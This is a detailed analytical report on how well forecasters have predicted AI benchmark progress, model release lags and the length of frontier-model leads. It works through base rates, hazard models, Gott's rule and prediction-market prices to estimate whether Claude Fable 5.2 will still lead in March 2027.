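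Cottier also estimated how long anyone else would have taken to discover GPT-3 or OpenAI's *scaling laws* if OpenAI had not published them. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a language model improves with more computing, data and parameters. His estimate was six months for either, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Nobody can check this estimate, and the wide interval is justified because the three methods he combined to judge how early GPT-3 had arrived disagreed badly. The trend in computing for typical models implied that GPT-3 was 25 months early. Adjusting for the largest models, which run ahead of that trend, cut this to 2 months, and a researcher's remark suggested 12. He weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

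Enough time has passed to check one of Cottier's forecasts, which gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models. Every developer in his case studies had published its model's architecture and training settings. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, and the company later withheld o1's training algorithm. The forecast looks right, though nobody has measured how secretive the three companies' publications are on average.

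However, lags did not get longer as secrecy increased. Open-weight developers matched GPT-4 within 16 months, and they matched o1-preview on several benchmarks in about four months. A forecast that used GPT-3's 23-month lag as a base rate would have overestimated both. Cottier had warned that his cases were few and came from one narrow field.

### How do benchmark records rise?

Extending a trend line assumes that progress will continue at a similar pace. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tested how common steady progress is. They collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, and sorted those with enough history into three groups by the shape of their record-score curves.

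| Shape of the record | Number of records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A steady trend would have described fewer than half of these records. A flat stretch is especially hard to interpret, because it can mean that methods have stopped improving, that researchers have lost interest, or that scores can't go any higher. The table also leaves out most benchmarks. About half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, too few to fit a useful trend.

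Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of all the progress on that benchmark:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (final record − first record)

If a record goes from 40 to 44 and then to 60, the two steps are 4 / 20 = 20% and 16 / 20 = 80% of the total gain. This is a good way to find sudden jumps afterwards, but when the record is at 44, a forecaster doesn't know the final record, so they can't tell that most of the progress is still to come.

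More elaborate curves don't solve this problem. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted straight lines and two kinds of S-curve to the records on five benchmarks. A straight line fitted two of them best. The best curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levelled off at 104%, although no model can score above 100%. Each fit used only seven to ten points. On MMLU, all three shapes fitted almost equally well, even though a straight line keeps rising and the S-curves flatten.

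### When does a benchmark stop being useful?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the top models, in 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

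saturation index = e^(−R²)

On the index, which runs from 0 to 1, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, but this difference was not statistically significant. A benchmark can become highly saturated within two years, so a forecasting question about which model will lead on it in two years may have no clear answer.

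The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how the analysis treats test size. To keep a few very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated each test as if it had the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85% on a test with 400 questions. Treating it as a 20-question test gives a saturation index of 0.79, which is high, while using all 400 questions gives about 0.01. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, of which there were five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

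Larger tests were less saturated, as expected, since more questions reduce the uncertainty in the formula. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so that result is weak.

Test makers have responded with much harder questions, and models have improved quickly on those too. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on their new test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. The tools may account for part of the gain.

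Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Forecasters in March had no upward trend on this test to extend. The scores on the two setups also differed by about 30 points, so a forecast that didn't specify the setup could have been right on one and wrong on the other.

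### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had created the MATH test, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the record score on 30 June of each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

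| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |

The MATH and MMLU results were far outside what the forecasters had considered likely. Even their forecast for 2025 on MATH was only 52%, which Steinhardt had thought was aggressive. Progress came about three years earlier than they predicted.

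The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, which Google announced on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a record rises in large steps, a forecast can be badly wrong about the score while being only a day off on the date, or the reverse.

The forecasters had some excuse, because Hypermind limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. The score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years later.

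Forecasters could have learned from earlier benchmarks that scores can rise quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's article noted that the record on LAMBADA, a language test, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH when the contest began, so low scores were weak evidence of how hard it would be to improve them.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He listed the ways a model might improve, such as larger size and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) shows that this worked fairly well. The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. He had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data, which made his forecast lower, and had overlooked the chance that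 the next record holder would train on less mathematical text than Minerva, which made it higher.

Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. Those on Hypermind were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in mid-2022 was 72.5%, when Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. This is modest evidence for Steinhardt's method, since he was grading himself on only two questions, but better evidence against Hypermind's MMLU forecasts, which had missed badly two years in a row.

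### Did experts do better than superforecasters?

*Superforecasters* are people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve, including four on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

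| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in all four cases, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability, partly because they knew the recent news. In the first round, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many of them didn't know that Minerva had scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts.

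The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So their low AI forecasts don't seem to come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

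Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH scores.

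The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Choosing people by their short-term accuracy may not help with longer forecasts, because in this tournament that accuracy had almost no correlation with what people believed about risks by 2100.

### The forecasts for 2025

The next large test began around the end of 2024, when the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025. 421 people took part, most of whom had worked on or studied AI for five years or less. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last column is the gain the median forecaster expected divided by the gain that occurred,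 both measured from the scores as updated after OpenAI announced o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
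| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two were nearly exact, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the test's seven tasks. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the result was then listed as 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error to almost 13 points.

The reasons participants gave help explain the two largest errors. On Cybench, many argued that the test was hard but didn't consider how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, participants expected scores to rise quickly to about 90% because scores on other benchmarks had done so after passing the halfway point. In Epoch AI's own runs, models had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had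 solved all of those. Participants overestimated the score by only seven points, but they expected nearly twice the actual improvement.

Forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion.

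Participants overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high", but it did. They correctly thought that the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own were more likely than not to rise from "low" to "medium".

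### How are the forecasts for 2026 doing?

Most forecasts for 2026 run to the end of December, but several already looked too low by spring. They concern the *time horizon*, a measure of progress used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need.

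The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median forecast. If the horizon doubled once more by December, it would reach 6.2 hours, well above all three medians.

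People who follow AI closely made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted that the horizon at a 50% success rate would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026) that this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That prediction was harder to score because it was less clear than Cotra first thought whether AI had done so.

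AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also found that AI had improved at coding faster than its forecasters expected. One of them cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises the expected growth over a year from 4.5-fold to 8-fold.

These are early signs from one measure. The AI Futures Project's wider survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Its questions have yet to resolve, but when they do, the results will show whether people have corrected the mistakes they made about 2025.

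A survey's median can also hide forecasters who are far more optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for benchmarks were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. If scores rise quickly, the median will look like a poor forecast even though many participants were right.

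### How long did AI take to pass human experts?

Older cases suggest much longer timelines. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published case studies of how long AI took to go from the level of human beginners to that of the best people. Chess took about 49 years, Go more than 30 and the video game StarCraft about 21. The exception was recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, where AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

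The time AI took to cross the range of human performance on MATH was closer to its time on ImageNet than in chess. Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50%, and took 90% as the level of an expert. Minerva passed 50% in June 2022, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% in January 2025, so AI crossed this range in at most 31 months. The comparison makes progress on MATH look slightly faster than it was, because a score of 50% is well above beginner level and leaves less distance to cover. Even so, a forecast that used board games as the reference class would have been wrong by decades.

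The difference is probably due more to the period than to the task. Work on chess began when computers were extremely slow, so researchers had to wait for better hardware. By the time Steinhardt's group released MATH, companies were already spending millions of dollars to train a single model that could attempt many tasks.

### Did the errors run one way?

Of 13 forecasts of AI benchmark scores, 11 were too low. Four came from the 2021 contest, four from the 2022 tournament and five from the 2025 survey. If each had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least 11 being too low would be only about 1%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and a single advance can raise several scores at once. But early results for 2026 point in the same direction.

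Outside benchmarks, forecasters erred in both directions. They underestimated revenue, but overestimated public concern and how well image models would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

Timelines based on the older cases of GPT-3 and chess were too long. Extending a recent trend worked better, and ignoring the trend was one of the mistakes in forecasting Cybench results. But recent trends gave no sign of Minerva's results or the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Steinhardt's method of listing possible improvements worked well on two questions, too few to show that it generally beats extending a trend.

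Many forecasters also gave ranges that were too narrow. Steinhardt thinks this is typical of beginners, who don't realise how wide a range must be to contain the answer 95% of the time. Wider ranges would have helped in 2022 even if nobody had foreseen Minerva.

Raising all the forecasts would be a poor way to improve their accuracy. If the 2025 participants had expected gains a quarter larger on each benchmark, they would have been closer on Cybench and OSWorld but further off on the other three. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, they would have forecast 92% instead of 88%, and the result was 81%.

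## How can the next lead be forecast?

If Claude Fable 5.2 still leads the Artificial Analysis index on 6 December 2026, it has roughly a 10% chance of staying first until 1 March 2027. Simple formulas give from 2% to 30%, because they make different assumptions about how the risk of losing first place changes as a lead gets older. Anthropic has a much better chance of leading in March, since its own next model may replace Fable 5.2.

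### The dates and the ranking

Anthropic released the model on 9 November, the date on *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As of 6 December, Fable 5.2 has led for 27 days. To still lead on 1 March, 85 days later, it would have to lead for 112 days in all.

The count starts on 9 November because it follows Epoch AI's rule, which dates a lead from public release. Artificial Analysis had already ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Carbon's general release to 10 November. Among models anyone could buy, Fable 5.2 therefore took first place from Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, which led with 58 points when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October.

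Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models, with 65 points at maximum effort, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that it scores 62 at one step below maximum, which only ties it with its closest rivals. This forecast is for the maximum setting.

The base rates below come from Epoch AI's index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index too often to provide a long record of leads. Using Epoch's figures means assuming that leads last about as long on one index as on the other. In October, Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index that may eventually provide a long record.

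### If the risk never changed

Statisticians use the word *hazard* for the chance that something ends on a given day, provided it has lasted until then. The simplest assumption is that a leader's hazard stays the same. If it is 2% a day, the leader has a 98% chance of surviving each day and a 0.98⁸⁵ = 18% chance of surviving 85 of them. More generally, if m is the mean length of a lead, the chance of surviving another t days is:

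chance of still leading = e^(−t / m)

A hazard of 2% a day corresponds to a mean lead of 50 days. In Epoch AI's record, 17 models led in turn over the 838 days from 29 February 2024 to 16 June 2026, which gives a similar mean of 838 / 17 = 49 days. With that mean, the formula gives e^(−85/49) = 18%.

That is slightly too low, because the last of those leads had not ended. With a constant hazard, the best estimate of the mean is the total time divided by the number of leads that ended, which is 838 / 16 = 52 days. This gives a 20% chance for Fable 5.2.

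Using the median gives a different answer. With a constant hazard, the median lead is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the mean. Epoch's median of about seven weeks would therefore imply a mean of 49 / 0.69 = 71 days, and the chance of a lead lasting at least 85 days would be e^(−85/71) = 30%.

Gott's rule uses none of this history. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in 1993 as a way to estimate how long something will last when you know only its age. Suppose you come across it at a random moment in its life. You are as likely to arrive in the first tenth of that life as in the last, or in any other tenth. For Fable 5.2 to lead for at least 112 days, 6 December has to fall within the first 27/112 of its lead, so:

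chance of lasting another t days = age / (age + t) = 27 / (27 + 85) = 24%

All these answers look too high compared with past leads. No leader since GPT-4 has lasted 112 days, and the longest lead in that time was o1's, at 98 days. Epoch's scores and release dates show 13 finished leads that lasted more than 27 days, as Fable 5.2's has. If each had an 18% chance of lasting another 85 days, the probability that none of them would is 0.82¹³ = 8%. That probability falls to 3% if each lead's chance was 24%, and to 1% if it was 30%.

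### Why the risk seems to rise

The difference between 18% and 30% suggests that the hazard is not constant. A constant hazard produces many very short leads and a few very long ones, which pull the mean well above the median. With a mean of 50 days, a third of leads would end within 20 days and about one in nine would last more than 110. In Epoch's record, hardly any leads ended within 20 days, and none since GPT-4 has lasted 100. The mean and the median are both about 49 days.

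Lead lengths that cluster like this suggest that a leader's risk of being overtaken starts low and rises. Companies that have just released a flagship model need time to prepare the next one, so a new leader is fairly safe at first, but the risk grows as its rivals' next releases fall due.

The simplest version makes the hazard proportional to the lead's age. The chance of lasting from day a to day b is then:

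chance = e^(−(π/4) × (b² − a²) / m²)

If a model's daily chance of losing the lead rises in proportion to how long it has led, and leads last 50 days on average, that chance is 1.7% on day 27 and 7% on day 112. If Fable 5.2 is still leading on day 27, it has only a 2% chance of still leading on day 112. The median lead in this forecast is 0.94 of the mean, which is much closer to the ratio for past leads than the 0.69 that a constant daily chance would give.

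But 2% is too low. The formula extrapolates beyond the leads it was based on, and it would have given GPT-4's 352-day lead almost no chance of happening. A developer that makes an unusually large advance can stay ahead through several rounds of its rivals' releases.

### Which releases are due before March?

A better way to allow for rising risk is to count the models that could take the lead. Sullivan (2026), in *Fast Company*, compared how often the two leading companies released flagship models in 2026. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second half so far. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51.

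OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. At OpenAI's recent pace, its next two flagships would arrive around 7 January and 27 February. Anthropic's next flagships would arrive around 31 December, 26 January and 21 February at the faster pace, or around 25 December and 9 February at the slower one. These two companies alone are therefore likely to release four or five flagships before 1 March.

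In the first half of 2026 the two companies released about eight flagships, and three of them took first place on Epoch's index: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. If each new flagship has a 3/8 chance of passing Fable 5.2, the chance that Fable 5.2 is still leading after four new flagships is (5/8)⁴ = 15%, and after five it is (5/8)⁵ = 10%. A sixth, for example from Google, would lower the chance to 6%.

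These chances aren't really independent. Releases also come in bursts, and TecAdmin lists eight new models between 9 and 18 November. Fable 5.2 kept its lead through that burst, which is some evidence of its strength and probably makes it fairly unlikely to lose the lead for most of December. The risk is higher in January and February.

| Method | Chance that Fable 5.2 still leads on 1 March |
|---|---|
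| Hazard that rises in proportion to age | 2% |
| Four to six flagship releases, each with a 3/8 chance | 6–15% |
| Constant hazard, from the mean | 18–20% |
| Gott's rule | 24% |
| Constant hazard, from the median | 30% |

The release count deserves the most weight because it uses the most information about the present case. Its range also falls between the overconfident 2% and the constant-hazard figures, which the record contradicts to varying degrees. The forecast here is therefore 10%, but anything from 5% to 15% would be defensible.

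A change to the index could also end the lead. Artificial Analysis revised its tests or weights in January, June, September and October 2026, so another revision before March is quite likely, and it might erase a margin of about three points.

The outlook for Anthropic is better. By Epoch's dates, first place passed from one company to another only seven times in those 838 days, or once every 120 days on average. Assuming the chance of such a change is the same every day, the probability that Anthropic keeps first place for all 85 days is e^(−85/120) = 49%.

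### Five more years of the Transformer?

Gott's rule is more useful when there are few comparable cases, as with the Transformer. Researchers published the design nine and a half years ago, so the rule gives it a 9.5 / 14.5 = 66% chance of lasting another five years. Counting from when it came into general use, about eight years ago, gives 8 / 13 = 62%.

The calculation assumes nothing is special about the moment when somebody asks, which is doubtful here. People are asking about the Transformer's future partly because hybrid designs are spreading, and if they ask mainly when a method looks threatened, the rule will be too optimistic. The calculation also assumes a fixed definition of a Transformer, and the figure should be higher if hybrids count.

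The few other cases available are less encouraging. Recurrent networks, generative adversarial networks and step-by-step prompting led their fields for 4, 5.5 and 2.3 years. Adding the Transformer's eight years so far gives 19.8 years and three replacements, or one replacement every 6.6 years. If the risk of replacement is constant, the chance of keeping the lead for another five years is e^(−5/6.6) = 47%. This estimate is based on only three replacements, and all the cases are famous methods.

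The two formulas treat age differently. With a constant hazard, a method that has lasted eight years is no safer than one that has lasted one. Gott's rule makes older things safer, which is plausible for the Transformer, because chipmakers and developers have spent years building around it. It is much less plausible for a leading model, whose rivals are closer to their next release every day. A probability of 55–65% for the Transformer seems reasonable under a broad definition. (The forecasts of around 97% for the Frankle–Rush wager cover less than four weeks, so they don't conflict with this.)

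### Why are leads so short?

A lead can be short because the frontier is rising quickly or because each new leader is only slightly better than the last. Suppose N models take the lead over T years and each gains g points on average over the one before. The frontier rises by N × g points in all, which must equal its yearly growth v multiplied by T. Rearranging gives the mean lead, T / N:

mean lead = average gain per new leader / yearly growth of the frontier

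Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. At that rate, with a mean lead of 50 days (0.137 years), each new leader should beat the previous one by an average of 15 × 0.137 = 2.1 points. The observed average is also 2.1 points, since the top score rose from GPT-4's 125.82 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29 over 17 changes of leader.

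Two points is a small step. If the old leader scored 50%, the new one would be expected to score 54% on a benchmark with the gentle slope that Epoch gives WeirdML, and 60% on one with ARC-AGI's steeper slope. *Worth Knowing*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that GPT-5 took first place on two popular rankings but beat rival models by only a few percentage points in most cases.

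Faster growth also shortens leads. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by about 8 points a year, and at that pace steps of 2.1 points would give a mean lead of 96 days. Faster growth since then would therefore have cut the mean lead nearly in half on its own. GPT-4 led for much longer than 96 days because it was a much bigger step. In data that Epoch extended to earlier years, GPT-4 scored 125.80 and the previous leader, GPT-3.5, scored 118.62, a gap of 7.18 points. At 8 points a year, the frontier would take 0.9 years to rise by that much again, and GPT-4 led for just under a year. Epoch's scores for models before 2023 are uncertain, so the close match may be partly luck.

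The formula applies only to averages. For individual models, the size of the step is a poor guide to how long the lead will last, as these recent cases from Epoch's July data show.

| New leader | Points gained over the previous leader | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.48 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.95 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.29 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.13 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.06 | 49 |
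| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.38 | At least 54 |

Of the five models whose leads had ended, Gemini 3 Pro made the biggest gain but had the shortest lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro just over three weeks later, and probably had it well under way before Google's release. How long a lead lasts seems to depend more on when rivals release their models than on the margin, at least when the margin is only a few points.

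### What could make leads longer or shorter?

More competitors would shorten leads even if the rate of progress stayed the same. If twice as many companies could take first place, twice as many releases might set a record. If scores still rose 15 points a year, the average gain per record would fall to one point and the mean lead to 25 days.

The number of serious competitors is hard to determine. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, with 60% of it now based on private tests or hidden answers. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new version. Google's best model was eight points behind, and the best open-weight model was 12 points behind, compared with three on the old version. These results suggested a contest between two companies, but the next day Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Carbon first.

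AI-assisted research could speed up progress at the frontier. According to Sullivan, Anthropic said that Claude models had been leading 26% of its AI research and development since August and helping with more than 90% of it. The evaluation organisation METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that internal models roughly double Anthropic's pace of progress, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, from a Macedonian news site.

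If that doubled the growth of the whole frontier and companies released a new model after every two-point gain, the mean lead would fall to 25 days. If they kept to their present release dates instead, each new model would gain about four points and the mean lead would stay at 50 days. The second outcome is closer to what Sullivan found for 2026. Anthropic was releasing models more often, but many were cheaper or repackaged versions, and the time between entirely new flagships had barely changed at either company.

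A Gartner analyst told Sullivan that companies also time releases to protect market share, win corporate customers and influence investors. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to sell shares to the public in the coming year, which gives each a reason to be in first place on particular dates. An outsider can't easily forecast this timing from benchmark scores.

If AI-assisted research helps one company, such as Anthropic, much more than the others, that company could lead for longer while each of its models leads for less time, because its new models would mostly replace its own previous ones.

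Concentrated computing power could have a similar effect. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores models could realistically reach with a given amount of training compute. They fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the limits barely moved, so using more compute was the surest way to raise scores. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the limit for a given amount of compute kept rising.

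If leading models follow the same pattern, companies with little computing power will rarely take first place on the first kind of task, but a new method could still put them first in mathematics. The tests over time used open-weight models released up to March 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about today's leaders. Computing power isn't enough by itself, as xAI's Grok 4 showed.

When a developer keeps a model internal, another developer's public lead can last longer. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The delay can also make the eventual release a larger advance, because the developer has had more time to improve the model.

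Governments can delay releases too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If every developer waits 30 days, the gaps between releases stay the same. Two models planned for 1 January and 1 March would come out on 31 January and 31 March, still 59 days apart. Only the model that leads when the rule takes effect gets a longer lead. A delay that applies to only some companies would change the order of releases and could help the companies that avoid it.

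Withdrawals are harder to handle. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether a model still counts as the leader while nobody can use it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a longer wait. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which Mowshowitz introduces in *AI #197* as a five-part plan for legislation, suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The developer could still sell the model in the meantime.

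The effect would depend on how much developers rely on their newest model to build the next one. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build each generation and can't start without the previous one. A 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to 175 days. If every leading developer were in that position and the gains stayed the same size, the mean lead would rise from 50 days to about 88. The effect would be smaller in practice, because developers would keep using the models they already had and most new leaders are probably not "much stronger" than the last. A law is also very unlikely to pass in time to affect who leads on 1 March.

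### Can prediction markets do better?

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi already cover similar questions. People trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%.

A typical monthly contract is a bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives the rules for August 2025. The winner was the company whose model scored highest on Arena's text ranking, without Arena's adjustment for answer style, at noon Eastern Time on 31 August. Ties were broken by alphabetical order of company name.

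Under these rules, the question is which company leads at one moment, while the forecast for Fable 5.2 follows a model over a whole period. A company could lose first place on the 10th, regain it on the 30th and still win. The two also use different rankings. Fable 5.2 was only eighth on Arena's text ranking in late November, when ITHome reported that Google held the top three places.

There are few published prices to judge these markets by, and the ones made months ahead look poor.

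| Date of price | Contract | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google, end of March 2026 | 74% | Anthropic led Arena's text ranking in March and early April |
| December 2025 | Google, end of June 2026 | 65% | By June, Google's price was about 6% and Anthropic's was 91% |
| Late July 2026 | Google, end of December 2026 | 12% | Google held the top three places in late November |
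| Mid-October 2026 | Google, end of October 2026 | 70% | Google probably led, since it was first in early October and mid-November |

The December prices come from The Deep View's *Prediction markets* and the June ones from Struct, a site that displays market data. One wrong favourite proves little, because an event with a 26% chance should happen about a quarter of the time. The March and June contracts are also closely related, so they are hardly separate tests. Still, traders in December were much too confident about how long Google's position would last. The October price comes from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). That outcome was easier to forecast, because rivals had less than three weeks to release something better.

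The July price is hardly a forecast. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* shows that people had traded only about $1,400 on Google's contract and $194 on OpenAI's. Two contracts for unnamed companies stood at 50 cents although nobody had traded them. By comparison, people had traded $1.78 million on Anthropic's contract for the end of June.

Studies of prediction markets in general are more favourable. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) reports that academics have mostly found them well *calibrated*, meaning events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, but also cites research showing that fairly small bets can move political markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trades. Political prices,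 for example, tend to be too close to 50%. The December prices for Google suggest that long-range AI contracts may be priced too far from 50%, but there is far too little evidence to correct for this.

Some traders may also have inside information. Fortune reports that US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who allegedly used the company's confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. Staff at AI companies know when their next models will come out, and those with access to private tests on Arena may also know how the models will rank. If they trade on that knowledge, prices become more accurate, but anyone who takes the other side is likely to lose money.

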